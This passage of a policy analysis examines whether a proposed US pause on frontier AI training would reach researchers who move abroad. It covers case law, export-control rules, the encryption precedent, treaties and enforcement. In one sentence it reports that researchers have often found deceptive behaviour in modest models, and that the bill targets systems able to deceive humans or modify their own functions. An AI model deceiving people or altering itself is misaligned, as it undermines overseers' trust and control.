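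In *Abitron Austria v. Hetronic International* (2023), the Court held that harm felt in the United States isn't enough on its own to bring foreign conduct under a US statute. Hetronic, an Oklahoma company that makes remote controls for heavy equipment, had won about $96 million from European firms that sold products under its trademarks, mostly to foreign buyers. The Court threw out the award because federal trademark law covered only infringing use in American commerce. By the same reasoning, training a model in Paris might not violate US law even if the model endangered people in Ohio.

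The sponsors say their ban applies to any "person or entity", but courts have repeatedly held that general words like these do not extend a law abroad. For foreign development, the sponsors' summary relies on international agreements, coordination with allies and export controls. If the operative clauses also treated domestic and foreign development separately, a judge would have good reason to apply the ban and the pause only within the United States. Congress could extend both abroad by adding a few words. Sanders and Casar compare their prison terms to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, and the federal statute on nuclear weapons expressly forbids taking part in their development "inside or outside of the United States".

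Prosecutors would have one good argument for a wider reading. In *United States v. Bowman* (1922), which concerned a plot to defraud a shipping company owned by the US government, the Supreme Court held that some criminal laws apply to citizens abroad even if they don't say so, because they protect the government and would lose much of their value if they stopped at the border. A prosecutor could say the same of a ban on machines able to overthrow the government, since such machines would be just as dangerous if someone built them in Dubai. The argument is weaker for the pause, which depends on the number of operations used in training and would end once a domestic department had written its rules. Few companies would want to rely on how a court would rule, but a lab could plausibly conclude that the pause did not cover work done wholly abroad.

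### US employers above and below the threshold

If Congress enacted the bill without a clause on conduct abroad, Hannah, Vikram and Wenjie would have no lawful frontier employer in the United States, regardless of their citizenship or their employer's attitude to the pause.

The threshold of 10^25 operations is low enough to cover startups as well as the big labs. Reaching it costs about $14 million with Nvidia H100 chips at $2 an hour, which even the materials-science startup Periodic Labs could afford.

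Researchers could still do serious work below the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese lab DeepSeek released in December 2024, competed with the leading American models of its day. A common estimate of training operations is six times the number of parameters (adjustable numbers in the model) used for each piece of text, multiplied by the number of pieces. DeepSeek-V3 used 37 billion parameters for each piece and trained on 14.8 trillion pieces, which gives about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the threshold. That model is far behind the frontier of late 2026, but Hannah could test new methods on models of that size and use the results in larger runs after the pause.

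Better methods would also let small runs achieve more. In 2024, researchers at Epoch AI, an institute that tracks AI trends, estimated that the computing needed to reach a given level of language-model performance halves about every eight months. If that rate continued through a two-year pause, a run just under the threshold at the end would perform as well as one about eight times as large at the start. The new department could lower the threshold in response, but not until it had a secretary.

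Two parts of the bill narrow this freedom. A startup could not fine-tune a model that someone else had trained above the threshold, even if the model was free to download. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was trained with nearly four times the threshold amount of computation. The bill would also ban systems with what Roll Call calls "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to deceive humans, modify their own functions or help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. If that ban applied to models of any size, a small company could break it with a model trained with far fewer than 10^25 operations. Researchers have often found deceptive behaviour in modest models. Work below the threshold would then be safest for people who study training methods and riskiest for those who build autonomous agents.

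For Wenjie, a job at such a startup would also meet his visa's employment requirement. Hannah and Vikram could wait without a job if they had savings. Whether any of them would see small-scale research as a substitute for frontier work depends partly on temperament. Someone who likes inventing new methods might lose little, but there would be almost nothing to do for a researcher whose skill is keeping a run on 50,000 chips from failing.

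### An order against one company

The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary restrict a single company. If the secretary restricted Hannah's lab, Hannah could resign and continue her work at a competitor, much as she could during a voluntary pause. California law would protect her move, but she still couldn't use her old lab's trade secrets.

A government order would bind her lab more firmly than a voluntary pause. During a voluntary pause, managers who see their best people leaving can restart the work whenever they choose, just as OpenAI decided when to end both of its pauses in 2026. A company under a government order can't do that, however many people it loses. It can offer higher salaries or different projects, but not the work its staff were hired to do. Its competitors would also have reason to expect a long restriction, so they could offer jobs with more confidence.

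Researchers might resign together and rebuild the same project under another name. Court injunctions are a rough guide to how the law would treat them. An injunction against a company also binds employees and others who know of it and act in concert with the company. It generally doesn't bind a former employee who acts independently, though a judge can extend it to a successor that exists to evade it. If the commerce secretary's orders worked similarly, Hannah could join an established competitor, but a new company formed by her whole team with her old lab's money might be bound too.

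An order against one company makes sense when the danger is specific to that company, such as poor security. If frontier training is dangerous in general, the order may only move the work to another company in San Francisco. The Sanders and Casar bill would prevent that, but it would also stop companies that had done nothing wrong.

### Foreign offices of US firms

Owen's London office can be a branch, which is part of the American company, or a subsidiary, which is a separate company incorporated under English law and owned by the American one. Google DeepMind's London business, for example, grew out of DeepMind Technologies, a British company that Google bought in 2014.

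Although the branch and the American lab are the same legal person, an American ban would not automatically cover the branch, because the presumption concerns where conduct takes place. In *EEOC v. Arabian American Oil Company* (1991), the Supreme Court held that the main federal law against job discrimination did not apply to an employee's treatment in Saudi Arabia, even though he was an American citizen and his employer was incorporated in Delaware. Congress amended the law within the year to reverse that result, so a company that moved its AI training to London could not count on the gap lasting.

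The difference between a branch and a subsidiary matters more for liability. Everything a branch does is an act of the American company, so if a court found that the statute covered the work after all, the government could prosecute that company directly and seek to dissolve it. A parent company isn't normally liable for its subsidiary's acts just because it owns the shares, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *United States v. Bestfoods* (1998). An American court also can't dissolve an English company, though it could order an American owner to surrender its shares.

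A subsidiary protects its parent only if the subsidiary actually runs its own work. If executives in San Francisco approve the training plan, choose the data and monitor the results, prosecutors can charge them for what they did there. A lab that wanted to rely on its English subsidiary would have to give the managers in London control over those decisions.

The location of the chips can matter more than either legal form. US labs' largest clusters are mainly in states such as Texas and Tennessee, and engineers in London use them remotely. The table shows the likely position if Congress had passed the pause without a clause on conduct abroad.

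| Where the researchers work | Where the chips are | Likely position |
|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | Texas | Covered |
| London | Texas | Covered, because the training happens in the United States |
| San Francisco | Norway | Uncertain, and dangerous for the researchers |
| London | Norway | Not covered |

Owen would therefore have to stop work on a run in Texas even though he never leaves Britain. American courts have applied federal law to people who use American computers from abroad. In 2001, for example, a federal judge in Connecticut refused to dismiss charges against Aleksey Ivanov, who was in Russia when he allegedly broke into a company's computers in that state. Britain would be unlikely to extradite Owen, because its treaty with the United States requires the conduct to be a crime in both countries. His employer, which owns or rents the chips, would be much easier to punish.

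Hannah's case would be harder to judge if she directed a training run in Norway from her desk in San Francisco. A defence lawyer would say that the training happened in Norway, and a prosecutor would answer that she did her part of the work in California. In *WesternGeco v. ION Geophysical* (2018), the Supreme Court applied a patent law to a company that had shipped parts from the United States for assembly abroad, because the law concerned supplying the parts, which happened in the United States. A court could treat developing a model the same way. Hannah would be safer in the London office, so a vaguely worded domestic statute could lead some people to emigrate when they might otherwise have worked remotely.

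A transfer within the company would be easier for her than any outside job. She would keep her unvested shares and would not face a non-compete clause. She could also use her employer's code, data and training recipe, because the company is entitled to share its secrets with its own staff. Vikram could make the same move, although a long absence would endanger his green card, and Wenjie could go if Britain gave him a visa. The company could transfer a whole team and its unfinished model if export rules allowed the model to leave the country. This route could move more capability abroad than a wave of resignations would, because a researcher who joins a rival takes only what she remembers.

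A lab can rent office space in London within weeks, but the power, buildings and cooling for tens of thousands of chips take far longer to arrange. Until the lab had enough chips outside the United States, the legal exit through its London office would be of limited use. A run at the threshold of 10^25 operations would be easier to arrange, because about 10,000 H100s could finish it in a month and American cloud companies already operate data centres abroad that could supply that many. A run a hundred times as large would be much harder to place.

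The lab would also lose American customers for the new model. Deployment in the United States is domestic conduct, so nobody could deploy an unreleased advanced system there during the pause, wherever it was trained. A company that had to pay for a huge training run from sales in Europe and Asia alone might decide to wait. When the pause ended, it would need a charter for its American business. The department might ask about foreign training when reviewing the application, or might refuse a charter to a company that had moved its work to London to avoid the pause.

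Congress would want to know how much AI work was already moving overseas before a slowdown. Without those figures, it would be hard to tell whether a new job in London after the pause was a response to the law or part of an expansion the company had already planned. The AI Sovereignty Act, H.R. 5288, proposed a study that could have provided them. Bill Sponsor's *AI Sovereignty Act* (2025) records no action on the bill after its introduction in the House on 10 September 2025.

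### Foreign-owned labs

A lab with no American parent could keep training outside the United States and could hire any of the four researchers. If it also had an office in California, that office would have to stop its frontier work. Mistral AI, in Paris, could therefore have to stop frontier work at an American site, and could offer the staff there jobs in France.

Hannah's legal duties to her old lab would still apply in France. Congress did extend the federal trade secrets law to acts abroad by US citizens, permanent residents and American companies, and by anyone else if part of the theft happened in the United States. In 2024 a federal appeals court in Chicago relied on that provision when it allowed Motorola to recover damages for a Chinese rival's radio sales around the world. So Hannah could train a model in Paris without breaking the pause, but her old lab could still sue her in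 the United States if she used its training recipe. It could also sue Wenjie if he had copied its files in San Francisco before he left.

For the same reasons, the statute would not stop any of the four from working in China or the Gulf, though how much they could do there would depend on the supply of chips. A separate Sanders bill, which proposes a moratorium on data centres, would restrict exports of key AI hardware to countries without comparable laws, according to congress.wiki's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

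When Casar presented the bill, he acknowledged that some people, including some in the technology industry, objected to a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement. He told reporters that no other industry lets companies make commitments based on their own tolerance for risk. That is a fair criticism of voluntary pauses, but it doesn't address the objection. A domestic law can bind every company in California and still leave each with a reason to expand in London. Roll Call reports that the bill would have the new department work with the State Department on agreements to ban superintelligence. Those negotiations would probably begin after the pause took effect, so foreign labs could recruit freely in the meantime.

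### What encryption companies did in the 1990s

American software companies faced a similar limit in the 1990s. Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it, and longer keys are harder to guess. The US government treated strong encryption as a weapon under its export rules. For most of the decade, companies could sell software with 128-bit keys at home but generally needed a licence to export anything stronger than 40 bits. In 1995 a French student, Damien Doligez, broke a 40-bit key in about eight days using spare computer time at his institutions. Foreign customers wanted better protection, and the export rules did not cover software that foreigners wrote abroad without American help.

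RSA Data Security, a Californian encryption company, used that gap in January 1999. It opened a subsidiary in Brisbane and hired Eric Young and Tim Hudson, two Australians who had written SSLeay, a free program for securing internet connections. The subsidiary could sell software with 128-bit keys that RSA could not freely ship from California. Network Associates, another Californian company, had done something similar the year before with its encryption program, PGP. The program's source code had appeared in printed books, which the export rules did not cover. A Swiss firm built a version from that code, and Network Associates' Dutch subsidiary sold it.

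Regulators had partly anticipated such schemes. The older munitions rules already required a licence to help foreigners develop controlled technology. When the Commerce Department took over commercial encryption in December 1996, it kept a rule against US persons giving foreigners technical assistance intended to help them make strong encryption abroad. RSA could therefore own a company in Brisbane, but it could not simply send its American engineers there to write the product. In 1997 Sun Microsystems announced that it would sell encryption software from Elvis+, a Moscow company in which it held a small stake. The Commerce Department investigated whether Sun's engineers had broken the rule by helping to write the software, and Sun held back the product.

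The government also sought support from its allies. In December 1998 the 33 members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, which coordinates export controls, agreed on limits for mass-market encryption software. By then the technology had spread too far to contain. In 1999 researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. In January 2000, after years of pressure from industry and several court cases, the Commerce Department let companies export most retail encryption after a single technical review. The foreign subsidiaries were one reason for the change, probably a minor one, but they made the controls look increasingly pointless.

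The episode supports the prediction that companies will use foreign subsidiaries when a rule allows it. It is weaker evidence that researchers will move. RSA found its engineers in Australia, and its American staff did not need to emigrate because they could still develop strong encryption at home. A pause on domestic training would prevent researchers from doing their work at home, so Hannah would have a better reason to leave than any of RSA's programmers had.

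Frontier AI is harder to move abroad than encryption was because it needs more hardware. Young and Hudson could write a competitive encryption product on ordinary computers, while a frontier lab needs a cluster that a government can see and count. A domestic pause would probably send small teams abroad first, for runs that fit on chips already installed there. The largest projects would follow only if companies expected that the pause would last longer than it takes to build new data centres, and that Congress would not forbid their American engineers to help, as the Commerce Department had done with encryption.

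## A US statute that follows US persons abroad

The encryption rule against helping foreigners applied to US persons wherever they worked. If Congress added a similar clause to a domestic pause on frontier AI, Hannah couldn't resume her work by moving to Paris, because the law would still bind her as a US citizen. Courts would apply the pause abroad only if Congress clearly said so, but the United States has written rules of this kind for decades, mostly to keep Americans out of foreign weapons programmes.

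### How section 744.6 works

The closest existing model is section 744.6 of the Export Administration Regulations, the Commerce Department's rules for products and technology with both civilian and military uses. Most of these regulations control goods, software and technical information, but section 744.6 controls what people do and can apply even if their work involves no American product. The department's export-control office first adopted such restrictions in 1991, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *End-Use and End-User Based Export Controls, Including U.S. Persons Activities Controls* (2024).

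For this section, the Bureau of Industry and Security uses the broad meaning of "US person" and adds most refugees and people with asylum, along with American companies' foreign branches. Anyone in the United States counts, so Wenjie is a US person while he works in San Francisco but not after he leaves the country, and Owen is one whenever he visits head office. CustomsMobile's *United States person or U.S. person* reproduces a separate Justice Department regulation that uses nearly the same words and gives the example of a visitor from a hostile country who counts as a US person during the stay.

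A US person needs a licence to "support" certain activities. The eCFR's *Restrictions on specific activities of “U.S. persons”* lists nuclear explosives and missiles in some countries, chemical and biological weapons anywhere, and military intelligence in China, Russia and several other countries. Support includes moving goods from one foreign country to another. It also includes "any contract, service, or employment" that the person knows may assist one of the listed activities, so doing a job without a licence can break the rule.

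The Bureau must refuse a licence for weapons work if the help would make a material contribution, and it applies a presumption of refusal for military intelligence. Someone who wilfully works without a licence can face 20 years in prison and a $1 million fine.

The list does not include commercial AI or most ordinary military work. In July 2024 the Bureau proposed adding to the list support for foreign armed forces and for a wider range of intelligence agencies, using powers Congress granted in December 2022. As of August 2026, section 744.6 did not include those additions.

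### Whether a job at a Chinese lab needs a licence

In May 2025 the Commerce Department applied these rules to AI training. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Policy Statement on Controls that May Apply to Advanced Computing* (2025) warned that access to advanced chips for training AI models could help military intelligence or weapons programmes in China and other countries under US arms embargoes. The activities it listed as possibly needing a licence included employment that a US person knows may assist the training of AI models for a company headquartered in one of those countries.

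Law firms summarised this guidance differently. WilmerHale's *US Export Controls on “AI Diffusion” Officially Paused* (2025) mentions the link to weapons and military intelligence in the body of its summary, but closes by warning of enforcement against services that assist AI training for Chinese parties in general. Steptoe introduces the guidance as covering models for military-intelligence and weapons uses. Any American who trained models at a Chinese lab would need a licence under WilmerHale's closing description, but most would not under Steptoe's.

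The wording supports Steptoe's reading. The sentence that introduces the list makes the licence requirement for every activity on it, including employment, depend on "knowledge" that the model will have a weapons or military-intelligence use. The statement also takes its definition of "support" from section 744.6, which has the same limits. As WilmerHale itself notes, the Bureau did not issue the guidance as a regulation. Working for a Chinese employer therefore doesn't by itself mean that Hannah needs a licence, but she does need one if she also knows that the model will serve military intelligence or a weapons programme.

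But the legal meaning of knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, Steptoe explains, and the Bureau forbids exporters to "self-blind", or deliberately avoid finding out. Hannah would clearly need a licence if her new lab had a contract to supply the model to a Chinese military-intelligence agency, but probably not if it sold a coding assistant to businesses. A lab that gives its models away is a harder case, because anyone can download them, including an army's analysts. A cautious lawyer would tell her to ask the Bureau before she signed.

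The Bureau could remove this uncertainty without a new law. Under Section 744.6, it can tell US persons, by individual letter or Federal Register notice, that an activity needs a licence because it could involve forbidden support. It used that power for Chinese chip plants in 2022 and could use it for frontier training at Chinese labs. Using it for a commercial lab in France would be much harder to justify. Congress gave the Bureau authority over US persons' work on particular weapons and for foreign military, security and intelligence services, and work for an ordinary AI company falls into neither category. A general ban on frontier work abroad would almost certainly need a new statute.

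### The rule on Chinese chip plants

On 7 October 2022 the Bureau announced that US persons would need a licence to support the development or production of advanced chips at Chinese plants, and the rule took effect five days later. Gordon (2022), in *Biden’s chip controls may force Chinese-Americans working in China’s semiconductor firms*, called it the first time export controls on China had extended to people, although the older rules on weapons already covered people.

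Nobody published a full count of the people affected. Gordon cites a Nikkei Asia estimate that the rule could affect hundreds of executives and professionals. A narrower count by the Wall Street Journal, reported in Asia Business Daily's *What about US export controls*, found at least 43 Americans in senior posts at 16 Chinese chip companies. Neither figure shows how many of these people did work that needed a licence.

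Employers acted before they knew exactly what the rules covered. Naura, a Chinese maker of chip equipment, told its American employees to stop research immediately, according to Gordon. ASML, the Dutch equipment maker, told its US staff to stop dealing with Chinese customers. Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a Chinese producer of memory chips, asked Americans in core technical posts to leave, and several had left by 24 October, according to Malay Mail's *China’s YMTC asks core US employees to leave* (2022). Fox Business' *Chinese chip maker fires all American workers* reports that a person close to YMTC told the Financial Times that this protected the employees as well as the company.

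On 28 October the Bureau of Industry and Security's *FAQs for Interim Final Rule* (2022) explained that the rule was narrower than many employers had assumed. It covered people who authorised shipments of certain items to the plants, or who delivered or serviced those items, but not clerical staff or engineers whose development work had no direct connection with supplying or servicing them. The law firm ArentFox Schiff complained in *Just the Facts* that this would have been useful three weeks earlier, before the plants asked people to leave. An analysis published by WITA, a trade-policy association, similarly concluded that the rule had not forced every American in the industry to resign, but that people were reacting to how they expected the government to enforce it.

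Pandaily's *Chinese-American Executives of Chinese Semiconductor Makers Face Challenges* cites a lawyer who saw two ways for Americans to stay, which were to change their duties or give up their citizenship. People at AMEC, a Shanghai maker of chip equipment, did both. After the rule took effect, the company said its research and production were normal, according to South China Morning Post's *China chip tool firm AMEC says its business operating normal*. Two American directors left its board for "personal reasons" in 2023, Zhang's *Tech war* reports, and one remained a senior manager. Shen's *China's top chip equipment maker sees two US executives step aside* reports that two other Americans, Ni Tuqiang and Yang Wei, gave up their status as core technical personnel the next year but stayed on as employees.

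AMEC's founder, Gerald Yin, was born in China, worked in Silicon Valley for two decades and became a US citizen before founding the company in 2004. Zhang (2025) reported in TMTPost that AMEC's 2024 annual report listed him as Chinese again, without explanation. Caixin's *From Silicon Valley to Shanghai* (2026) reports that he planned to sell 0.046 per cent of the company's shares to pay taxes connected with his change of nationality. He held 0.664 per cent, so he would be selling about 7 per cent of his stake.

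This experience suggests that even a vague rule on US persons can remove people from sensitive jobs within days. It is weaker evidence that the rule stops them from helping, because a former core engineer who stays at the company can still advise her replacement. Company filings also cover only directors and named technical leaders, so they leave out ordinary engineers who quietly resigned or changed citizenship.

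Many of the Americans at Chinese chip firms had built careers and families in China, and the rule threatened jobs they already had. Hannah lives in San Francisco and would have to move abroad to take a forbidden job, so the same penalties would probably deter her more easily.

### Senator Hawley's bill

In January 2025, Senator Josh Hawley introduced S. 321, a much broader ban on work for China. The bill, the U.S. Senate's *Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act of 2025* (2025), would bar US persons from intentionally conducting AI research or development within China, or anywhere else for or with a Chinese "entity of concern". Prosecutors would not have to show that the work was connected with weapons or intelligence.

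The bill's entities of concern include the Chinese government, the Communist Party, the army, and every university and research institute organised under Chinese law. They also include every company that is organised in China, has its headquarters or main place of business there, or trades its shares mainly on a Chinese exchange. The bill counts Hong Kong and Macau as part of China. It also covers any AI research within China, so Hannah couldn't avoid it by joining an American company's laboratory in Beijing.

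The bill's definition of AI is just as broad. It includes software that uses computation to make or aid decisions, which would cover a program that plans delivery routes. The bill has no compute threshold, and its research ban has no licensing procedure.

It covers fewer people than section 744.6, though. It applies to citizens, permanent residents, American companies and universities, and companies that US persons control, but not to everyone who is in the United States. Wenjie could work remotely for a Chinese lab from his flat in San Francisco without breaking the research ban, as long as his visa allowed the work. A separate clause would ban anyone from exporting AI technology or intellectual property, including trade secrets, to China, so he still couldn't legally give the Chinese lab his old lab's training recipe.

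Hannah could face a fine of up to $1 million for breaking the research ban, and a company could face one of up to $100 million. Hannah would also lose any federal licences, contracts, grants and public benefits, and be barred from federal financial assistance for five years. The government could sue her for a further civil fine and triple damages. The research ban carries no prison term, but the bill would make the offence an "aggravated felony" in immigration law. The government could then deport Vikram if he were convicted, while Hannah, as a citizen, would keep her right to live in the United States.

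The Senate referred the bill to its Judiciary Committee on 29 January 2025, the day Hawley introduced it. Like the Sanders and Casar bill, it will lapse on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### A ban on frontier work anywhere

S. 321 would let American labs continue at full speed, so it is not a slowdown. Even if Congress passed it together with a domestic pause, Hannah could transfer to London, join Mistral in Paris or take a job in Abu Dhabi, as long as she did no work with a Chinese organisation. To prevent those moves, Congress would have to forbid US persons to take part in frontier training for anyone. It could do that with a short clause like the one in the federal statute on nuclear weapons.

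Such a clause would affect foreign labs that had never employed Hannah. Many already have American citizens on staff and would have to move them off frontier projects or let them go, much as YMTC did. A British lab that removed people because of their nationality might also face discrimination claims in British courts.

The effect on Owen would depend on whether his office was a branch of an American company or a separately incorporated subsidiary. The definition in section 744.6 includes foreign branches but not foreign subsidiaries. If the office were a branch, his employer would have to stop the work there. If it were a subsidiary, Owen and his British colleagues could continue, but Hannah couldn't advise them and executives in San Francisco couldn't approve the run. Under the definition in S. 321, which also includes companies under American control, the subsidiary would have to stop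 too.

Congress could easily reopen some of these exits by accident. One existing definition of a US person, in OpenJurist's *15 USC 8101*, leaves out people who live abroad and work for foreign employers. If Congress copied it into a pause law, Hannah could work for Mistral once she settled in Paris. The current rule on chip plants deliberately exempts Americans who work for companies from the United States or listed friendly countries, unless the business is majority-owned by a company from China or another embargoed country. A similar exemption in an AI law would please allied governments but let Hannah continue the work that Congress had stopped at home.

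The nuclear-assistance rules, 10 CFR Part 810, combine a broad ban with exceptions, and they apply whether or not anyone knows of a link to weapons. Under the Atomic Energy Act, people within US jurisdiction need the Energy Department's authorisation to take part, even indirectly, in producing plutonium or enriched uranium abroad. The department authorises most civilian work in advance for a list of trusted countries, and reviews projects in other countries, including China, case by case. A civilian purpose does not excuse working without authorisation. In 2017 a federal judge sentenced Allen Ho, a naturalised US citizen, to two years in prison for recruiting American experts to help a Chinese state-owned nuclear power company without authorisation. An AI version could let Americans work freely in countries with a matching pause and require a licence everywhere else.

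The table compares these rules. The last column assumes that Congress used the definition in section 744.6 and made no exception for allies.

| Researcher | Section 744.6 today | S. 321 | Ban on frontier work anywhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah | Needs a licence for a Chinese lab only if she knows of a weapons or military-intelligence use | Chinese employers closed, other countries open | All exits closed |
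| Vikram | As for Hannah, while he keeps his green card | As for Hannah, with a risk of deportation | All exits closed until he gives up his green card |
| Wenjie | As for Hannah, but only while in the United States | Free to work for Chinese employers, but can't export trade secrets | Exits open once he leaves the United States |
| Owen | Free to move | Free to move | Free to join a foreign-owned lab, but his present office must stop if it is a branch |

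### The researchers it would miss

Even a worldwide ban would stop covering Wenjie once he left the United States. Trade secrets law would still apply to him, but the government would have little control over what he had learned lawfully. In its 2022 guidance, the Bureau accepted that a foreigner who has already received controlled technology keeps the knowledge, and it required no new licence for it.

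Vikram would have to give up his green card, which he can do by filing a form. He would lose the right to live in the United States, which would make the decision hard if his family wanted to stay. Congress would give him time to prepare if it passed the ban months before it took effect, but the chip rule allowed five days.

Hannah's way out would be slower and more expensive. She would have to renounce her citizenship in person before a US consular officer abroad, and would become stateless unless she had another nationality. Yin could return to the nationality of his birth, an option Hannah may not have. She would probably also owe an exit tax, which treats wealthy people who renounce as if they had sold their assets. If her shares had gained $5 million, she could owe about $1 million at current rates.

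How much these gaps matter depends on how many frontier researchers are not US citizens. No lab publishes that figure. An unverified list of 44 people on Meta's superintelligence team leaked in July 2025. The investor who circulated it said that half came from China and three quarters were first-generation immigrants. But some of those immigrants may have become US citizens, and other companies' teams may have a different makeup.

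Doctorate figures give a rough idea of the wider pool of researchers. More than half of those who earn computer science doctorates at US universities hold temporary visas. ICAS's *Coming Home* reports that students from China received 17 per cent of all US doctorates in science and engineering in 2020, and that about 87 per cent of China-born PhD graduates without US citizenship from 2005 to 2015 intended to stay in the country. Many of those who stayed will have since become permanent residents or citizens, so figures for new graduates probably overstate the share of senior researchers who could escape the ban by leaving.

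For illustration, suppose that among 100 frontier researchers in the United States, 50 are citizens, 20 hold green cards and 30 have temporary visas. A purely domestic pause would leave all 100 free to do the work abroad. A ban that followed US persons would reduce that number to 30, or 50 if every green card holder gave up permanent residence. The ban would have a substantial effect even if the real foreign share were much larger, but it would still fail if a few of the people who left knew a whole training recipe.

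The government could extend the ban to more people by offering them green cards. Wenjie would then remain a US person after moving abroad, and would also have a better reason to stay in the US. But someone who wanted to keep the option of working abroad might refuse.

### Free speech

Opponents could argue that a ban on frontier work abroad violates the First Amendment's protection of speech, because researchers work largely by exchanging ideas and writing code. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a case about the encryption controls, a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code. On this view, if the government punished Hannah for explaining a training method to colleagues in Paris, it would be punishing her for speech.

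The government's best reply is *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), in which the Supreme Court upheld a law against giving foreign terrorist organisations training and expert advice, even on peaceful activities. The Court accepted that Congress could restrict help given in coordination with such groups, while people remained free to speak independently. A ban on working for a foreign lab would restrict similar help. But Congress had strong evidence that terrorist groups were dangerous, and courts might defer to it less readily about a commercial lab in an allied country.

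A court would probably accept a ban on running or directing a large training job, since the government would be regulating the operation of a computing cluster. A ban on discussing research would be much harder to defend. The Bureau's 2024 proposal for section 744.6 would have excluded published information, university teaching and fundamental research, which the Bureau described as its longstanding policy. S. 321 has no such exclusion. A US professor who emailed an unpublished AI result on any subject to a co-author at a Chinese university could break the law.

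The exclusion would make a ban easier to defend in court but less effective. Hannah couldn't join the lab in Paris, but she could publish her best method, and the lab could use it.

### Enforcement abroad

The US government can't inspect a lab in Abu Dhabi at will, and it may not learn that Hannah is advising one by video call. Even if it charges her, it probably couldn't have her extradited from a country where the work is legal. Critics can therefore argue that the ban would restrain honest researchers but do little to stop those determined to evade it.

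The ban could still deter Hannah if she wanted to come home. Virgil Griffith, a US citizen and cryptocurrency developer living in Singapore, spoke at a cryptocurrency conference in North Korea in 2019. FBI agents arrested him at Los Angeles airport later that year. His lawyers argued that he had only given a talk based on public information, but in 2022 a judge sentenced him to more than five years in prison for conspiring to break US sanctions.

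In 2021, US prosecutors also settled charges against two US citizens and a former citizen over hacking work for a company in the United Arab Emirates. The three had helped run operations for the UAE government without the export licences that the State Department required, and they agreed to pay about $1.7 million. Frontier researchers might be easier to find than hackers, because there are only hundreds of them and labs tend to announce famous recruits. But a lab could hire a less famous engineer without announcing it.

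Harsh enforcement could also drive away people the government wanted to keep. From 2018 the Justice Department's China Initiative investigated scientists suspected of passing technology to China. In 2021 the department charged Gang Chen, a professor at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and dropped the case a year later. Chen said the programme had created "unwarranted fear" among academics, according to Gordon. ICAS reports that 2,621 scientists of Chinese descent left the United States in 2021, compared with 900 in 2010. The pandemic and better opportunities in China may explain part of the increase, so the figures don't show how many left out of fear.

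A ban on frontier work anywhere would have less of this problem than S. 321, because investigators would have no special reason to concentrate on people with Chinese colleagues or relatives. But it would be much harder to enforce without help from other governments. If Hannah kept her US citizenship and openly took a job in Paris, American prosecutors could wait for her to come home, but the French police would have no reason to stop her from working.

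## A restriction shared by allies or by most AI powers

The French police would have a reason to stop Hannah if France had also banned frontier training. Under a shared restriction, she would break local law by doing the work in any country that had joined. How many destinations this rules out depends mainly on whether China joins.

An allied restriction would cover the United States and friendly countries such as Britain, Canada, Japan and the members of the European Union. Hannah could not avoid it by moving to her lab's London office or to an independent lab such as Mistral, but Chinese labs could keep training and hiring. A multilateral restriction that included China would rule out those labs as well, and she could then go only to a country that had stayed out.

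Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, estimated how quickly other developers would catch up if the leading ones paused. If the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months. If the United States and China both stopped but nobody enforced the halt elsewhere, the next closest developer would probably catch up in a couple of years. These rough guesses leave out the recipes that departing researchers might take with them. They still suggest that a restriction shared by the United States and its allies would add little delay beyond an American one, because the closest rival is Chinese in both cases.

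### How an agreement comes to bind a researcher

A treaty binds governments, and each government then has to bind the people under its authority. In Britain, a treaty can't create a crime until Parliament passes a law. American courts won't enforce most treaties against individuals until Congress does the same.

The Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, requires each member to ban chemical weapons activities on its territory and to extend its criminal law against them to its own nationals anywhere in the world. Countries began signing it in January 1993, and it came into force in April 1997. Britain passed the required law in 1996 and the United States in October 1998.

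If an AI treaty copied the clause on nationals, British law would apply to Owen abroad just as American law applied to Hannah. China would have to pass a similar law, which would cover Wenjie. The table shows where each could lawfully do frontier work under three versions of the treaty, assuming that India and the Gulf states don't join and that American law also covers green card holders.

| Researcher | Allies ban the work on their territory | Allies also bind their nationals abroad | China joins and does the same |
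|---|---|---|---|
| Hannah | Any non-member, including China | Nowhere | Nowhere |
| Vikram | Any non-member, including China | Any non-member, including China, once he gives up his green card | Remaining non-members, once he gives up his green card |
| Wenjie | Any non-member, including China | Any non-member, including China | Nowhere |
| Owen | Any non-member, including China | Nowhere | Nowhere |

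Vikram has a way out under every version of the restriction because he is an Indian citizen. India has no frontier lab, but if it didn't join, no member's law would apply to Indian citizens after they left the member countries. Their freedom to work elsewhere would matter more than any jobs India could offer them.

A shared ban would also remove an obstacle to extraditing people from Britain to the United States, because frontier training would be a crime in both countries. But some countries refuse to extradite their own citizens, and the United States and China have no extradition treaty. If Wenjie broke the ban and went home to China, Chinese prosecutors would have to charge him themselves.

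Members would also need to set the same threshold and count operations towards it in the same way. Suppose the treaty bans training runs above 10^24 operations, but one member counts only pretraining. A lab there could stop pretraining just below the limit and then do any amount of reinforcement learning. Hannah could transfer to that country and do work that was illegal at home, even though both governments claimed to have adopted the same rule.

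Inspectors would have to check whether labs complied with a shared restriction. Fortune (2026) reported that in July 2026 employees of the leading labs called for governments to coordinate internationally on building tools to verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

### Delays and exemptions

Members could adopt the law at different times. If Congress acted at once and Britain took a year longer, American labs could spend that year moving people and projects to London. Britain's law would eventually stop the work, but the labs would keep what they had learned. The treaty could avoid this by taking effect only when every member had passed its law, but then the slowest member would delay the slowdown for everyone.

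A government can also weaken the rule when putting it into national law. When Congress implemented the Chemical Weapons Convention, it let the president refuse an inspection on national security grounds and barred inspectors from sending samples abroad for analysis. An AI law might have a similar exemption for defence. Hannah could then resume frontier work on a military project if she obtained a security clearance, while Wenjie probably could not.

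### Which absences would matter

Britain could weaken the restriction more than any other ally by staying out of it. Google DeepMind has its headquarters in London, and OpenAI and Anthropic have offices there. Owen could stay in his job, and his colleagues from San Francisco could join him.

Mistral in France and Cohere in Canada train their own language models. Neither could easily absorb hundreds of people from the largest labs. But both already have chips, customers and staff who know how to train large models, so a new hire would be useful at once.

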